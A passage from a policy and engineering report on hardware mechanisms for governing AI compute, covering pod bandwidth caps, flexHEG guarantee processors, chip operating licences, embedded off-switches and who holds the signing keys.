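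One reply is to set a much lower limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s, a thousandth of the figure BIS suggested. They measured traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Conventional training of two small language models sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers on average, while a language model answering questions sent about 10 KB/s. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters using DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the exchanges, which stood out clearly from the traffic of a model in use.

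That is encouraging, but it was one attempt at evasion, on four chips, with a basic version of a method from 2023. The monitor was also software running on the owner's machines, and its designers call it "trivially spoofable". The experiment supports the claim that training and running a model produce very different traffic, but it is not evidence that the limit would hold against an owner determined to get round it.

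Another reply is to limit each pod's memory. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the chips have to store gradients and other working data along with the parameters. In DiLoCo, each group of chips also has to hold a complete copy of the model. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, proposes pods just large enough to run today's largest models. The company estimates that training a model ten times larger would take about 60 times the memory of one pod. It would also cap each pod's traffic at one gigabit a second and add a router that assigns requests to pods at random, making it hard to use pods together.

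Lucid Computing estimates that training such a model under these conditions would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. It produced the figure with the AI model Claude, and nobody has built or attacked the system. The estimate also depends on the cap, and at ten gigabits a second the penalty would be a tenth as large. The memory argument applies only to models larger than today's. The brief acknowledges that the design gives weaker guarantees for smaller models, which may be what a country several months behind the leaders most wants to train.

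Neither reply deals fully with reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of running the model, something pod limits are designed to allow. In May 2025 Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on scattered machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their limit may not work against such training and leave the analysis to later work. This gap matters more as developers spend a larger share of their computation on reinforcement learning.

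### Running models and scientific computing

A company that serves a model to many customers runs many copies of it, and the copies do not need to communicate with one another. If one copy fits inside a pod, only questions and answers have to cross the pod's boundary.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin work this out for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy would have to exchange about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step, or on the order of 100 GB/s with a step every ten seconds. In use, a rack of 72 chips might process 10,000 tokens per chip each second. At two bytes per token, the traffic is about 1.4 MB/s, roughly 100,000 times less than in training. Images and video reduce the difference only slightly. In the tests on A100s, image generation produced the most traffic of any model in use, peaking at about 0.7 MB/s.

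Loading the model is more of a problem. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 is 671 GB, which would take 11 minutes to load at 1 GB/s but nearly eight days at 1 MB/s. Eight days would be too long for an operator that updates its models every few weeks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts of faster transfer, or having a trusted server check each model before it enters the pod.

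The stricter designs would also change how companies work. Under Lucid Computing's proposal, a pod could only receive requests and return answers. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, a computer outside the pod would have to do it and submit the result as a new request. The company expects ordinary text services to need only modest re-engineering. The change would be much more disruptive for researchers, who often debug or fine-tune models on the same machines that run them.

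Scientific computing could suffer more. A weather simulation, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns them to different chips. At every time step, neighbouring blocks exchange the values along their shared edges, so the chips communicate throughout the run, as they do in training. Counting bytes alone would not distinguish a simulation from training. Simulations that fit in one pod would run normally, but the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has about 38,000 GPUs, enough for nearly 150 pods of 256. Laboratories like Oak Ridge would need an exemption or a much higher cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test any scientific programs.

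### How slow is slow enough?

The three proposals that name a figure are far apart.

| Proposal | Limit at the boundary | Chips in the group | Limit per chip | Time to send 280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 1 GB/s | Up to 256 | 3.9 MB/s | 4.7 minutes |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 72 | 1.7 MB/s | 37 minutes |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 2 | 0.5 MB/s | 3.2 days |

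The limits per chip are within a factor of eight of one another. That makes sense for running models, since a larger pod serves more customers and needs a higher total limit. But a given model's gradient is the same size however many chips share a pod, so the pod's total limit determines how much training slows. A large pod with a high total limit may therefore be a poor compromise, even if its limit per chip looks strict.

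None of these figures would suit every data centre. The limit of 1 MB/s comes from a cluster of four chips and is lower than the 1.4 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves calculate for a rack of 72. Lucid Computing estimates that a fully loaded rack could need 30 to 60 MB/s if customers sent it mostly images.

Ansari found in April 2026 that no quantitative analysis had established which bandwidth would prevent frontier training but still permit legitimate high-performance computing. In the test on A100s three months later, Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the threshold partly by looking at graphs, as they acknowledge. A proper study would have to measure the traffic of commercial services and scientific programs on current hardware and compare it with the minimum communication a frontier training run needs. That minimum keeps falling, so a limit chosen when a chip is designed may be too high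 to prevent frontier training by the time the chip is on sale.

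## A guard processor on the chip's data path

A bandwidth cap applies equally to a weather simulation and a forbidden training run, and it becomes less effective as training methods improve. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are intended to avoid both problems. The design would add a small second processor, the guarantee processor, which inspects the accelerator's work and applies rules that authorised parties can change later. A secure enclosure would protect both processors from physical tampering.

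### The proposal and how it changed

The computer scientist David Dalrymple (davidad) devised the original concept, and the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argued for it. ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned three reports, which appeared in April 2025.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) required that owners be able to trust the hardware not to help anyone violate their confidentiality. In the original vision, the device would enforce agreed rules entirely by itself. It would have no bugs, send nothing to any authority, and refuse any update that would change this.

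*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Dalrymple co-wrote, nonetheless concludes that early versions probably cannot achieve this. A chip cannot measure malicious intent, and nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for an automatic check. New hardware also shouldn't be trusted so completely until it has been widely used. Someone would have to inspect the devices occasionally, which would require a register of owners and locations. The reports therefore broaden the concept so that an owner might use the guarantee processor only to prove claims to others, or the processor might also enforce rules.

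### What the Interlock reads, checks and reports

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a component they call an Interlock, which sits on the accelerator's main data path. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through it, so the guarantee processor depends much less on the accelerator's own circuits for information.

Incoming data is encrypted. The Interlock decrypts it and checks that an approved device sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. Instructions come by the same route, as small programs called kernels. A kernel might direct the accelerator to multiply two blocks of numbers. The Interlock could probably read the accelerator's memory as well. The guarantee processor uses all this to build a compute graph, a record of which operations produced each block of data and from which inputs.

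The developer's software would help by declaring the operations. For a simple model, it could declare all of them in advance. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 chooses the experts for each token during the run, so its software would have to declare operations as they happen.

To test these declarations, the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell accelerator. If this lets it repeat one operation in 192, it would have a 0.5 percent chance of detecting a single false declaration, but a 99.5 percent chance of detecting at least one in a thousand false ones. False declarations on the scale of a training run would be very hard to hide, provided the owner could not predict the sample.

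The record could become too large to manage. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would add 10 kilobytes a second, so a cluster of a million would produce 10 GB/s, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. For most rules, the guarantee processors would have to divide the record among themselves and summarise it.

If a workload breaks a rule, the Interlock can block the operation or withhold the results. Otherwise it encrypts the results and sends them on with a signed "receipt". One receipt might list how many operations each of three accelerators contributed. Guarantee processors could combine many receipts into a single statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number or the model's design.

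Proving that something did not happen takes more work. A developer that wants to show it has trained no larger model needs receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time. Petrie and colleagues explain that the receipts must add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

### Encrypted cluster formation

Encryption also determines which chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure called encrypted cluster formation, which in outline works as follows:

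1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its recipients, either from a table stored on the device or from an outside authority that has to approve the connections.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy with each recipient's public key, and sends out the copies.
4. Each recipient recovers the session key with its own private key and can check that the sender has approval too.
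5. The sender encrypts its traffic with the session key, and only the approved recipients can read it.

An owner could still plug another chip into the network, but the data reaching it would be useless. The procedure could enforce a Fixed Set, or a cluster limit that the authority adjusts over time. The choice in step 2 affects privacy, because an authority that approves connections can map every cluster, whereas a local table reveals nothing to outsiders.

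Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, since training often involves sending the same data to many chips. An attacker who compromises one device can therefore read the traffic of every device that sends to it, and might be able to forge that traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgery but not stop eavesdropping. Some network switches do arithmetic on data in transit, and could keep doing so only if they became flexHEG devices themselves.

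### Counting operations without counting any twice

Thresholds like the EU's depend on the number of operations in a training run. Counting operations on one chip is fairly simple, but chips in a cluster constantly exchange results, so a single running total would count some work repeatedly.

In an example from Petrie and Aarne, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

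Their solution is for each Interlock to keep a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data. It sends the whole log along with any data. The receiving Interlock compares the logs entry by entry and keeps the larger number:

new count for chip *i* = max(own count for chip *i*, received count for chip *i*)

| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
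| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Each log totals 3,000 at the end. Before a run, the operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and the Interlock starts a new count under a new identifier. If a chip were moved to a new job without this reset, its old count would carry over.

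The log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. That is reasonable for gradients, but tensor parallelism uses much smaller and more frequent messages, and sending 30 megabytes takes 0.6 milliseconds even at 50 GB/s. Intermediate devices would probably have to summarise the counts of whole groups, as the report suggests.

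The count is too high in that it includes all work that could have influenced a result, even work that had no influence. It also leaves out work whose results a chip never sent, such as failed attempts at generating training data.

Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem, because a file that looks like training data could contain the results of an earlier run. An auditor could inspect such data and sign a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data does. Alternatively, the Interlock could accept only data that was at least a few months old. If each run were limited to 10^26 operations and outside data had to be three months old, a developer trying to reach 10^27 would need ten runs and would spend more than two years waiting between them.

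Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from training together. This seems optimistic, because methods such as DiLoCo exchange data so rarely. Petrie and Aarne's other safeguard, a running total of all unexplained data, is more promising because it limits how much the clusters can exchange, however long they take.

### Starting with the network card

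The quickest way to build an Interlock may be to adapt the network card, or network interface controller. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and they can read an accelerator's memory directly. Amazon uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between cloud customers. Petrie and Aarne call the card the most promising component for outside developers to modify.

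To keep an owner from replacing the card, the enclosure would have to hold both the card and the accelerator. Another weakness is that NVLink traffic bypasses the card, so the 72 accelerators in a Blackwell rack can exchange data without it. The card would have to monitor that work by reading the accelerators' memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify those readings. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace.

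A firmware-only version would use processors that the accelerator already has. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors that handle management and security and have direct access to the chip's state. At the other extreme, a manufacturer could build a guarantee processor into the accelerator itself.

| Version | Security | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | Depends on the chip's existing protections, and outsiders cannot easily audit it | No new hardware, but needs the manufacturer's help and signature | Shortest |
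| Attached hardware | Easier to separate from the accelerator, so it relies heavily on the enclosure | New cards and enclosures, and a more secure supply chain | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
| Built into the accelerator | Hardest to remove or deceive | A redesign of every type of accelerator | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last estimate combines one to four years for the redesign with the time that older chips remain useful for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before the biggest data centres were complete. The most secure version would have missed that date even if a manufacturer had started when they published, because the lower estimate would then fall around the end of 2028.

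### Changing the rules and trusting the design

A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them, for example any five out of seven. These parties could be governments. Replacing the whole system might require more signatures than adjusting one number within a set range, and an update could change who has to approve the next one.

Owners who only want to prove something can install updates when they like, because the receipt lists the rules it covers. Enforcement is harder, since an owner could avoid a stricter rule by not installing the update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the accelerator if the processor goes too long without an update, perhaps three months.

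Some parts would be impossible to update. Ansari notes that replacing an obsolete cryptographic method built into hardware means replacing the hardware. Designers might also include a basic set of permissions that nobody could revoke, to protect owners from abuse. Any security flaw in those permissions would be permanent unless the owners agreed to a repair.

Back doors are a serious concern when someone has the power to change the rules on other people's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They add that commercial chipmakers rush to beat competitors, leaving less time for security testing, and that buyers can rarely judge how secure the chips are.

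They would therefore prefer open designs, which anyone can examine. OpenTitan and Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, are possible starting points. Manufacturers often regard an accelerator's design as a trade secret, but a guarantee processor is small and separate enough that its design could be published. It would still have to do more than a root of trust normally does, including repeating calculations and controlling encryption at 800 gigabits a second or more.

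Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. Inspectors could take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published plans, but some malicious changes are extremely difficult to find. Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms control researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust.

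As a fallback, Aarne and Petrie propose using two guarantee processors, one made by each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They give overhead rising from 5 to 10 percent as an example of a tolerable increase. The two blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted, or one enclosure inside another.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting equipment where the data centre connects to the outside world, with no processor shared between the two sides. The inspecting side's processor computes hashes of all traffic, and optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let each side check the other's equipment. The inspectors can later request the data used to compute any hash and have a secure facility check it.

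This makes a forbidden workload's results hard to take out secretly, though not yet hard enough. It does not stop the workload from running, which an Interlock might do. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still leak about 40 megabits a second through its models' answers, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect more exactly repeatable computation to prevent most of this leakage.

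### Speed, failure and disguised workloads

An Interlock has to keep up with the links it guards. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption on an H100 by assuming 75 operations per byte and dividing by the chip's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second:

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Connection towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
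| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might do better. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider a 1 to 2 percent increase in total cost acceptable in normal circumstances, and 5 percent if regulations require it. Encrypting NVLink could fit within those limits, but encrypting memory probably would not. The hardware would also become outdated quickly, since an Interlock built for the H100's NVLink would have only a quarter of the capacity that Rubin needs.

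Delay matters as well as bandwidth. The usual encryption method lets a circuit do most of its work before the data arrives, which in principle almost eliminates the delay. In practice, the H100's existing encryption slows its traffic to the server. Authenticating only a secret, random sample of the data would take less computation, but it would leave the traffic readable, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that its security would be much harder to establish.

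Putting the Interlock on the only path to the accelerator also creates a single point of failure. If it breaks, the accelerator is cut off, and if an attacker defeats it, every rule that depends on it fails. Combining its measurements with others, such as power use, would make deception harder but would not keep the accelerator connected if the Interlock broke.

Even a perfect Interlock could struggle to identify a workload. Software that classifies workloads by their general patterns will make mistakes, and an owner who can test it repeatedly may eventually find a forbidden workload that passes. A verified compute graph is more reliable because it records the operations themselves, but the same operations can serve different purposes. For example, Petrie and colleagues note that someone could use a model that searches for software vulnerabilities either to repair a system or to attack it.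 They also point out that a developer could build a large system from several smaller models, each below the limit. A rule about the number of operations is therefore much easier to enforce than a rule about misuse.

### Prototypes

In the second half of 2024, before the full reports came out, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a funding round for the idea, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), with support from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* later offered between $2 million and $10 million for a broader range of designs, including secure bandwidth limiters. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working flexHEG system would cost $10 million to $100 million.

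By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype took detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. These measurements are difficult to falsify without altering the hardware, but a device that measures power from outside is not on the data path, so it cannot encrypt or block anything. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were also developing software that uses keys already in commercial processors to sign a record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record can support an honest developer's claims, but it does not prevent anyone from running different software.

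Much of the newer work concerns network equipment outside the accelerator. Amodo Design, which built the bandwidth-limiting network cards mentioned earlier, is also prototyping network taps, devices that copy or hash passing traffic so that inspectors can check it later. Of the 17 areas of engineering in its status report, only four were active and seven were "not on track", according to *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap. Physical security was among those seven, and nobody had begun testing the recomputation method by attacking it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* adds that the algorithms have advanced significantly, but there has been almost no progress on what is needed to deploy them.

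In June 2026, the design by Cankaya and colleagues existed only as a simulation. It handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of a typical data-centre connection's capacity. They expect specialised hardware to reach full speed. No one appears to have published a working Interlock that inspects, encrypts and controls the traffic of a modern accelerator.

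## Licences that decide whether a chip may run at full power

An operating licence needs much simpler hardware than a guarantee processor does. The chip only has to check whether somebody has recently authorised it to run, whereas a guarantee processor has to inspect an accelerator's work. The January 2024 RAND report that proposed the Fixed Set also proposed Offline Licensing, in which the chip needs no constant connection to the licence issuer. CNAS published a similar idea the same month.

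### How a licence runs out

O'Gara and colleagues describe RAND's scheme as a combination of licences, meters and throttling actions. The licence is a small file that sets how much work a particular chip may do. The issuer signs it, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change. The owner can therefore copy a licence but cannot raise the permitted amount.

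The meter counts the chip's work, and RAND's candidate measures include running time, energy, multiply-accumulates and data moved to memory. The choice depends on what the regulator wants to limit. A meter on NVLink traffic would mostly affect models that run or train across many chips, while energy and clock cycles show only how heavily someone is using the chip. Modern GPUs already track many of these quantities.

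Throttling starts when the allowance runs out. The chip might shut down, lose a single capability such as fast memory transfers, or run everything at reduced speed. At 1 percent of full speed, a one-day job would take 100 days.

To renew the licences, the owner sends the issuer a list of chips and loads the new files the issuer sends back. If the data centre is isolated, someone could carry the files in on a drive.

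O'Gara and colleagues think licences would be useful for chips sent to countries where theft or resale to a restricted buyer is likely. A smuggled chip would keep working until its licence expired, and the smuggler would then have to deceive the issuer to get another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes Offline Licensing as a "controllable pause button" that a national regulator or treaty body could use to stop large-scale AI development by no longer renewing licences.

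### A version for existing chips

The RAND and CNAS reports left most of the engineering open. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It works like this:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence. The owner can store several in advance, so that work need not stop at each renewal.
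2. The chip checks that the licence carries its own device number, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computation at all.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
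5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The device number stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number stops the owner from using it twice on the same chip. The licence number works only if the record of used licences survives a loss of power and the owner cannot alter it. Chips have little memory that meets both conditions. Petrie suggests using spare one-time fuses, like those that block old firmware, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds left.

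If each licence uses up one fuse, 100 fuses would last five years only if the chip needed no more than one licence every 18 days. But a chip also loses whatever remains of its current licence when it powers off, so an owner who restarted it every week would run out of fuses in less than two years. Larger licences would not prevent this. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number at each start and wait for a signed reply. This needs no permanent record, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

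Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last a little over six days. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With licences that lasted a month, the same cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations before a refusal to renew had any effect. Licences meant for pausing training therefore need to be short. Longer ones may be enough to deter smuggling, because few buyers will pay full price for a chip that stops in a month or two.

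Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To address this, Petrie proposes attestation, in which the chip would sign a report showing that it had used its old licences, and the regulator would require this report before sending more.

According to Petrie, the scheme needs firmware verification, protection against old firmware, and secure permanent memory. Nvidia's documentation suggests the H100 has all three, although it does not state how much of that memory is free. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that deployment was possible within a year. More than two years later, Nvidia does not appear to have released anything of the kind.

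Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat a firmware licence, but expects them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Firmware flaws are more worrying, because a single signed version with a vulnerability would remain usable on every chip whose owner declined to update. CNAS would deal with this by making the chip stop unless its firmware is current.

Rohlf (2024) compares these schemes to the digital locks on films and games, and doubts that patching will be so straightforward when the chips are in an adversary's hands. He thinks a licensing mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value. The iPhone's security hardware has held up well, but he doesn't find this reassuring because a state would spend far more on unlocking AI chips than anyone spends on unlocking phones. His main concern is whether the cost of an attack rises with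 the number of chips. It would if the attacker had to extract a different key from each chip, but a software flaw that works on every chip would make the attack cheap.

### Intel's paid licences

Intel has already sold chips that need a licence for some of their functions. Through its Intel On Demand programme, buyers of fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors could pay to switch on circuits already in the chip that speed up particular jobs, such as encrypting or moving data. They could make a single payment or pay for metered use.

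Each Intel on Demand licence worked on only one processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs*. Under the instructions in Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, the customer looks up the processor's identification number, downloads an activation key and uploads it through the server's management page. Intel's technical documentation also describes an attestation service, whose signed report a customer or supplier could use to verify the processor's licence state and usage meter. Intel has therefore put chip-specific licences, metering and signed reports into a commercial product.

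The stakes were much lower, though, because a Xeon without an On Demand licence still did all its ordinary work, and someone who bypassed the lock would have saved some money on an optional feature. No state had a reason to send one to a laboratory to break the lock. The programme shows that licensed features are practical to build, but it gives very little evidence about whether they can withstand an owner determined to bypass them.

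Intel archived the supporting software for its pay-as-you-go chip licensing scheme in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits they felt they had already bought. The newer Xeon 6 processors also lack the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

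An operating licence would be harder to sell because it locks the whole chip and gives the buyer no new feature. But Petrie argues to manufacturers that governments might let them sell licensed chips to customers who could not otherwise buy them.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

With a firmware licence, one mechanism controls whether the chip runs, so an attacker who defeats it can use the whole chip. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) proposes spreading that control across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that sends data left or right.

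Each block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and the chip collects the nonces from all its blocks for the owner to send to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce. When a block receives its licence, it checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the logic the block controls stops working.

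Petrie calls this a dead man's switch because the chip stops unless approval keeps arriving. A switch that waited for an "off" signal would be useless against smugglers, who could disconnect the chip and shield it from radio signals.

The nonces are there to make old licences worthless. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* imagines a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 × 10^12 licences. A nonce of 128 bits has 2^128 possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is

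3.65 × 10^12 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 10^−26.

A security block contains only the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit, so opening the chip would not reveal a secret. Attestation, by contrast, depends on a private key inside the chip.

The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is

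10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent.

That would be about 4 square millimetres of the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. The real area could be larger, since memory packs transistors more tightly than logic and the blocks also need wiring for their nonces and licences, but even three times as much would be acceptable. The layout is probably a bigger obstacle than the area, because engineers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a design with very little margin in its signal timing.

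Renewal would also be more cumbersome than with a single licence file. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes make 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 GB for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Petrie's own figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip fits a design with fewer than 1,000 blocks. The operator of an isolated data centre may dislike sending out that much random data, because it looks just like encrypted secrets.

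All of these mechanisms are still only proposals. Ansari places on-chip metering, the category that includes these blocks, in the second-lowest of his four grades, which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### Many blocks or one security module

In CNAS's design, a single hardened security module on each chip checks the firmware and the licence, and blocks the chip if either is out of date. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal is similar but more elaborate. Ansari also considers adapting the H100's existing performance counters. This would be the cheapest option, but he judges it the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

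| | Thousands of blocks | One security module |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | An attacker has to disable most blocks without damaging the logic beside them | One successful attack is enough |
| Exposure | The blocks lie all over the chip, with no single boundary to protect | Small enough to harden or enclose |
| Faults that stop a lawful user | Thousands of places for a fault, in circuits that nobody can update | Fewer places for a fault, but one can stop the whole chip |
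| After a power cut | Every block needs a new licence | The chip can start on a stored licence, if it has memory to record used ones |

Petrie argues that an attacker, who normally needs to succeed only once, would have to succeed thousands of times against a chip with thousands of blocks. This holds if the blocks fail independently, but identical blocks do not, because they would all contain the same circuit mistake and a stolen signing key would unlock them all at once. The proposal therefore mixes several kinds of block, which use different signature methods and in some cases no cryptography. This is a sensible precaution against a shared flaw, but it does not protect against a stolen key if every kind of block accepts licences from the same authoriser, and it requires engineers to get several designs right instead of one.

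The security blocks also have to work reliably for lawful users. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping its logic at some point in the chip's life. If each chip had a single security module with the same reliability, the owner of 10,000 chips would probably never see a failure. With 10,000 blocks on every chip, about 1 percent of the chips would have at least one block that fails, so the owner would expect about 100 affected chips.

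The effect of a faulty block depends on what it controls. Manufacturers already sell chips with faulty sections switched off. The full H100 design has 144 streaming multiprocessors, for example, but Nvidia sells it with 132 enabled. If a block that controls only one multiprocessor fails in the factory, that multiprocessor could be switched off too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but says the industry's normal testing methods should keep the risk low. That may well be true of random faults. A design error that appeared only after a year or two of use would be much worse, because it could disable a whole generation of chips and no update could repair the circuits.

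Power cuts are an underrated problem. Under the proposal, licences would last for days, so that an operator who loses contact with the authoriser has time to arrange a satellite link or send storage devices by road. But a chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it powers off. If a storm cut both the electricity and the network, the data centre would sit idle after the electricity returned until someone sent out the new nonces and brought back the licences. Petrie's earlier firmware design handles this better, because the chip can restart with the next stored licence.

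### Who holds the signing key

The main objection to licensing is that whoever signs the licences can stop other people's computers by declining to sign. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such centralised power could hinder legitimate business and restrict personal freedom. A hospital or foreign government that relied on licensed chips would also have to worry that someone might steal the signer's key or pressure the signer.

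A thief who copies the signing key can issue unlimited licences, which removes the limit but does not stop lawful users from working. To stop lawful users, someone has to keep genuine licences from reaching them by destroying every copy of the key, cutting communications or forcing the signer to refuse to issue them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping backups of the key in several places. Backups protect against the key's destruction, but not against an order from the signer's own government to refuse licences.

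Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This makes theft harder, but if *k* of *n* members must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a licence by refusing.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Members who can block renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures on a licence makes it harder to forge, but also makes a shutdown easier because any signer can refuse. If an agreement between the United States and China required both to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres. If one signature were enough, each would license its own chips and the licences would restrain neither. Neutral members could provide the deciding signatures, but only if each government trusted them to resist pressure from the other.

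Another reply is to keep the scope of licensing narrow. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre chips under export controls, and a meter that counts clock cycles does not show the signer what the chip is computing. But the scope could easily grow. Petrie lists a simple transition to finer controls among the aims of the firmware design, and the 2025 proposal suggests that later licences might permit only particular models. Supporters count this flexibility as an advantage, but a buyer could reasonably see it as a reason not to rely on promises that the scope will stay narrow.

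Longer licences would protect buyers better, because a signer could not win a month-long dispute by refusing to renew a one-year licence. They would also weaken the signer's ability to pause chips, which could keep running at full power until their licences expired.

Open designs help with a different worry, that the chip contains functions its makers have not disclosed. Petrie recommends outside audits and rewards for people who report flaws. The off-switch proposal and flexHEG both include inspecting dismantled chips. Even if these checks ruled out hidden functions, the published licensing function would still let someone else stop the chip.

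### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back door, and the regulator does not appear to have published evidence of one.

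The following month Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected such mechanisms on principle as well. He called a hardware kill switch a permanent flaw outside the user's control and a gift to hackers, and pointed to the failure of the Clipper chip. He also rejected comparisons with the remote-wipe feature on phones, which is optional software that the owner controls.

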